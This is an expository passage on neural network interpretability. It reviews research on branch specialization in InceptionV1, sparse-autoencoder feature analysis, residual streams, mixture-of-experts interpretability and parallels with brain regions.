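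All six ImageNet networks they tested divided into groups more cleanly than their shuffled copies did. Three were residual networks, two were VGG networks, which have no branches, and the sixth was Inception-V3, a successor to InceptionV1. Inception-V3 also had especially clear groups in absolute terms, probably because of its branched design. Results for smaller networks were mixed, and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 mostly did no better than their shuffled copies. The earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

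*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), the other study, searched trained networks for the weights that each task needs. A network that learned both addition and multiplication tended to use different weights for the two, especially in its middle layers. But a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers also used mostly different weights for each pair, so it learned addition twice. Weight sharing depended more on where the tasks' inputs and outputs were than on how similar the tasks were. Similar functions therefore don't automatically end up together, although curve features might, because they build on many of the same inputs.

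In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues also found weights that mattered almost only for a single class. Neither team tested whether color and black-and-white features form separate groups.

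## Does branch specialization make a network easier to understand?

Voss and colleagues wanted units of study larger than circuits, and they called a specialized branch a kind of "neural network brain region". But *Branch Specialization* does not test whether such regions make a network easier to interpret.

"Branch Specialization" only implies an argument for why specialized branches might make a network easier to understand. If one branch contains a whole family of features, a researcher could study the branch as a unit instead of tracing every neuron separately. The researcher could also guess what an unlabeled neuron does from the branch it is in.

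That guess would often be wrong, because curve-related neurons make up only 31% of mixed3b_5x5. The branch is still a useful hint, since this is five times their share of the whole block, but it is safer to infer a neuron's branch from its family than its family from its branch. If the same split appeared in a retrained InceptionV1, someone looking for curve detectors could start with mixed3b_5x5 and leave the block's other 384 neurons for later.

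### Features that cross branches

A network can use superposition to store more features than it has neurons, representing each feature as a combination of neurons that overlaps with others. Counting neurons therefore misses features that have no neuron of their own, and it can't show whether a feature's neurons are all in one branch.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find such features. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

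x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x lists the activity of every neuron at one position in the image, and b is a constant. Each d lists one feature's weight on every neuron, and each f is how active that feature is. At any position most of the f's are zero. The weights in d show how much of a feature lies in each branch.

Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches, including mixed3b_5x5, to save computation. Gorton expected the network to represent each feature with the smallest filters that could capture it, which would put all of a feature's neurons in the same branch. The mixed3b_5x5 SAE found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers. It also split one neuron, which the Circuits researchers had labeled a double curve detector, mainly into two curve detectors and a weaker double one. So neurons did not correspond one-to-one with features, even in the best-studied family.

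Gorton then trained an SAE on all of mixed3b. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5x5 branch, but no feature had more than about 80% of its positive weight there. Some features had almost none, and many were spread over several branches. A dictionary trained on one branch therefore misses features that cross branches, and Gorton found this overlap much more significant than expected. In early results from later blocks, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, but in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were very concentrated in the 5x5 branch.

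*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* covers the five blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov trained each sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a whole block, with 16 features per neuron. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the k most active features at each position (here, k = 32) and sets the others to zero. The encoder and decoder used the same weights, which reduces the number of features that never become active.

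In mixed4b and mixed4c, the 5x5 branch seemed to specialize in animals in a certain pose or position, such as facing left or right. In mixed4d and mixed4e, it seemed to focus more on particular species, while color features had much of their weight in mixed4d's 1x1 branch. Bozoukov also traced features through three blocks, from animals facing left or right, to animal faces, to dog legs and fluffy white fur. All of these features had a large part of their weight in a 5x5 branch. If this pattern is common, researchers could follow related features from block to block by looking at branches with the same filter size.

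Features for animal parts had between 40% and 60% of their weight in mixed4d's 5x5 branch, which has 64 of the block's 528 neurons, or 12%. How concentrated this makes them depends on how the share was calculated. Both Gorton and Bozoukov based their shares on a norm, which measures the length of a list of weights. If they divided one ordinary (Euclidean) length by another, a feature spread evenly across the block's neurons would score √(64/528), or about 35%, so 40% would be barely above an even spread. The equivalent figure for mixed3b_5x5 would be 45%, well below Gorton's 80%.

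Bozoukov offers examples of a trend, not a full taxonomy. The dictionary for mixed4d alone has 8,448 features, and the paper shows only a few of them. Animal features would also be easy to find in any branch, because more than a hundred of ImageNet's thousand categories are dog breeds. Establishing that a branch specializes in animal poses would require counting animal-pose features in the other branches too.

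### Residual blocks as branches

A residual network is a chain of blocks, each of which computes a change to its input and adds it on. With an input x and two blocks, F₁ and F₂, the result is

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

This running total is the residual stream. Because the network only adds to it, *Branch Specialization* treats the blocks as parallel branches whose outputs are summed. The comparison is loose, since F₂'s input includes F₁'s output. It is most accurate when F₁ changes the stream so little that F₂'s output would be much the same without that change. Voss and colleagues typically saw blocks specialize in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, where they suspected that a block's exact depth matters little.

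"Branch Specialization" concludes that, in a residual network, researchers should pay close attention to the units inside the blocks and might find the residual stream "unusually polysemantic". Each block has its own neurons, but all the blocks read from and write to the same stream, so one channel of the stream may carry information for many blocks.

Later work on transformers, the residual design behind most language models, raised a problem with the prediction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that some operations in a network, such as replacing negative values with zero, encourage features to line up with single neurons because they treat each neuron separately. A transformer's residual stream has no such operation. Rotating its axes and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream's channels are therefore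 arbitrary axes, and a channel might respond to unrelated things for that reason alone. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looks for features in the neurons inside transformer blocks instead.

The axes are not completely arbitrary, however. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) compared 12 language models, nine of them transformers. It matched each axis in one model with the most similar axis in another and measured their correlation on sentences not used for the matching. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes correlated more strongly in all 12 comparisons. They also matched human brain responses to language better than rotated axes did. Still, a rotation chosen to maximize the match did better than the original axes.

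This doesn't show whether the prediction is right, because an axis can be polysemantic and still recur across models. Voss and colleagues were also writing about image networks, and results from transformers may not apply to an image network like ResNet-152. It replaces negative values with zero after each addition, which favors features that line up with channels in its residual stream.

The advice to study units inside blocks has more support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. But a set of neurons that explains one answer may not explain the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), disabling the neurons behind a task hurt performance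 on that task far more than disabling those behind a different task, but only a small fraction of the neurons involved in each example recurred across examples of the same task.

### Measuring whether modularity helps

Researchers have since tested whether more modular networks are easier to interpret, though their modules differ from Inception's branches.

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues divided a layer's neurons into clusters, then trained the network with a reward for keeping its strong connections within those clusters. For each category of CIFAR-10 photographs, they removed the parameters that weren't needed to recognize it and counted those left. The circuits that remained had on average 61.25% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one, ranging from 33% to 90% more across the ten categories.

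A smaller circuit leaves less to examine, but nobody measured whether people understood it better. Training also had to reward clustering throughout. InceptionV1 was trained without such a reward, and its architecture separates the branches.

Mixture-of-experts language models are closer to branched networks. Some of their layers contain many parallel networks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a learned router picks a few experts, and the model adds up their weighted outputs. InceptionV1 has no router and runs all four branches at every position.

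Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared the neurons in experts with those in ordinary language models. They trained simple classifiers to recognize each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from the activity of only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to recognize a concept, the network has probably not spread that concept over many neurons. Across 12 models, the classifiers were more accurate with neurons from experts than with neurons from ordinary layers, and the gap was largest when they used only one neuron.

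The comparison may make the experts look better than they are. The researchers used the best expert they could find for each concept and tested it only on the tokens its router had sent to it, so the router had done some of the sorting before the neuron was tested.

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert. A second model used the label to judge which of 20 passages activated the expert. They scored these judgments with F1, which combines the share of activating passages the second model found with the share of its choices that were correct. Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1.

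Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tried the same labeling method in a harder test, with 15 passages that activated the expert and 85 that didn't. They compared it with a list of the expert's most frequent tokens and with their own method, which describes an expert by up to 45 SAE features:

| Method | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "active" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
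| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Labels from SAE features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The original test used ten passages of each kind, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. The judge in the new test also had stricter instructions.

But Lasy and colleagues also found that individual experts covered several topics. They sorted SAE features into about 50 groups by meaning and, for each expert, looked at the 20 features that best predicted when it was used. Those 20 came from about 11 groups on average, whereas they would all come from one group for a single-topic expert and from about 17 under random assignment. One expert responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices.

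Features of one kind are also split between experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that mattered for just one kind of text, such as mathematics or medicine. Between 66% and 83% of these neurons were in experts with more than their share of them, and the rest were elsewhere. The researchers didn't measure whether this organization made the neurons easier to interpret, but the pattern resembles the one Gorton found in mixed3b.

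Together, the studies of experts support studying single neurons more than treating a whole module as having one function. It's also unclear whether dividing a network into modules is what makes it easier to understand. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on records of chess games, where the board position provides known features to look for. For each property of the board, they scored how well the best single neuron detected it. Widening the layers of an ordinary model, with no experts, raised the score to 0.53. SAE features from a narrower model scored 0.45 at a similar total size. Making fewer neurons active at once usually helped too.

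The benefits seen in mixture-of-experts models may not carry over to InceptionV1's branches. Those models meet both conditions because they have many experts and use only a few at a time. InceptionV1's branches divide up a layer of fixed width and all run at every position, so they meet neither condition.

### Branches and brain regions

*Branch Specialization* compares branches to actual brain regions. Its closest example is V2, an area of the primate visual cortex with alternating stripes of tissue. Neurons in one type of stripe respond to orientation or brightness, while another type contains neurons that respond to color. Patrick Mineault, who read a draft, pointed out the similarity to AlexNet's color split. Voss and colleagues hesitated to claim an explicit parallel, noting that they had no expertise in neuroscience and were unsure how useful the connection was.

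Nolan and Hawes were more enthusiastic in their comment. They were struck that specialization emerged without complex rules for each branch. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanisms. If separating pathways is enough to make them specialize, the important mechanisms may be those that separate them. Their example was the brain's two main visual streams, one for identifying objects and one for locating them.

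AlexNet's identical branches support this point better than InceptionV1's do, because InceptionV1's branches have different filter sizes, which is itself a simple branch-specific rule. Nolan and Hawes also assumed that specialization appears even without branches, but the evidence for this is thin.

They proposed building networks whose branches resemble pathways in the brain, disrupting parts of those networks, and comparing the effects with animal experiments in which neuroscientists switch chosen neurons on or off with light or drugs. A similar approach might help with disease. Early Alzheimer's disrupts very specific groups of neurons, so researchers could disable the corresponding units in a network to see which abilities suffer.

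Such experiments could also show whether a branch works as a unit, which counting features can't show. The standard test in neuroscience is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse. Li and Deza's experiments with two-branch networks came close to this test, but Voss and colleagues report no such test on InceptionV1.

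Whether two functions appear separate can depend on what researchers disable. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on several tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, disabling the neurons that seemed most specialized produced no double dissociation between these two tasks (a score of 0.00). Disabling combinations of neurons, found by rotating the axes, raised the score to 0.37. The two functions were partly separate, but both were spread over the same neurons.
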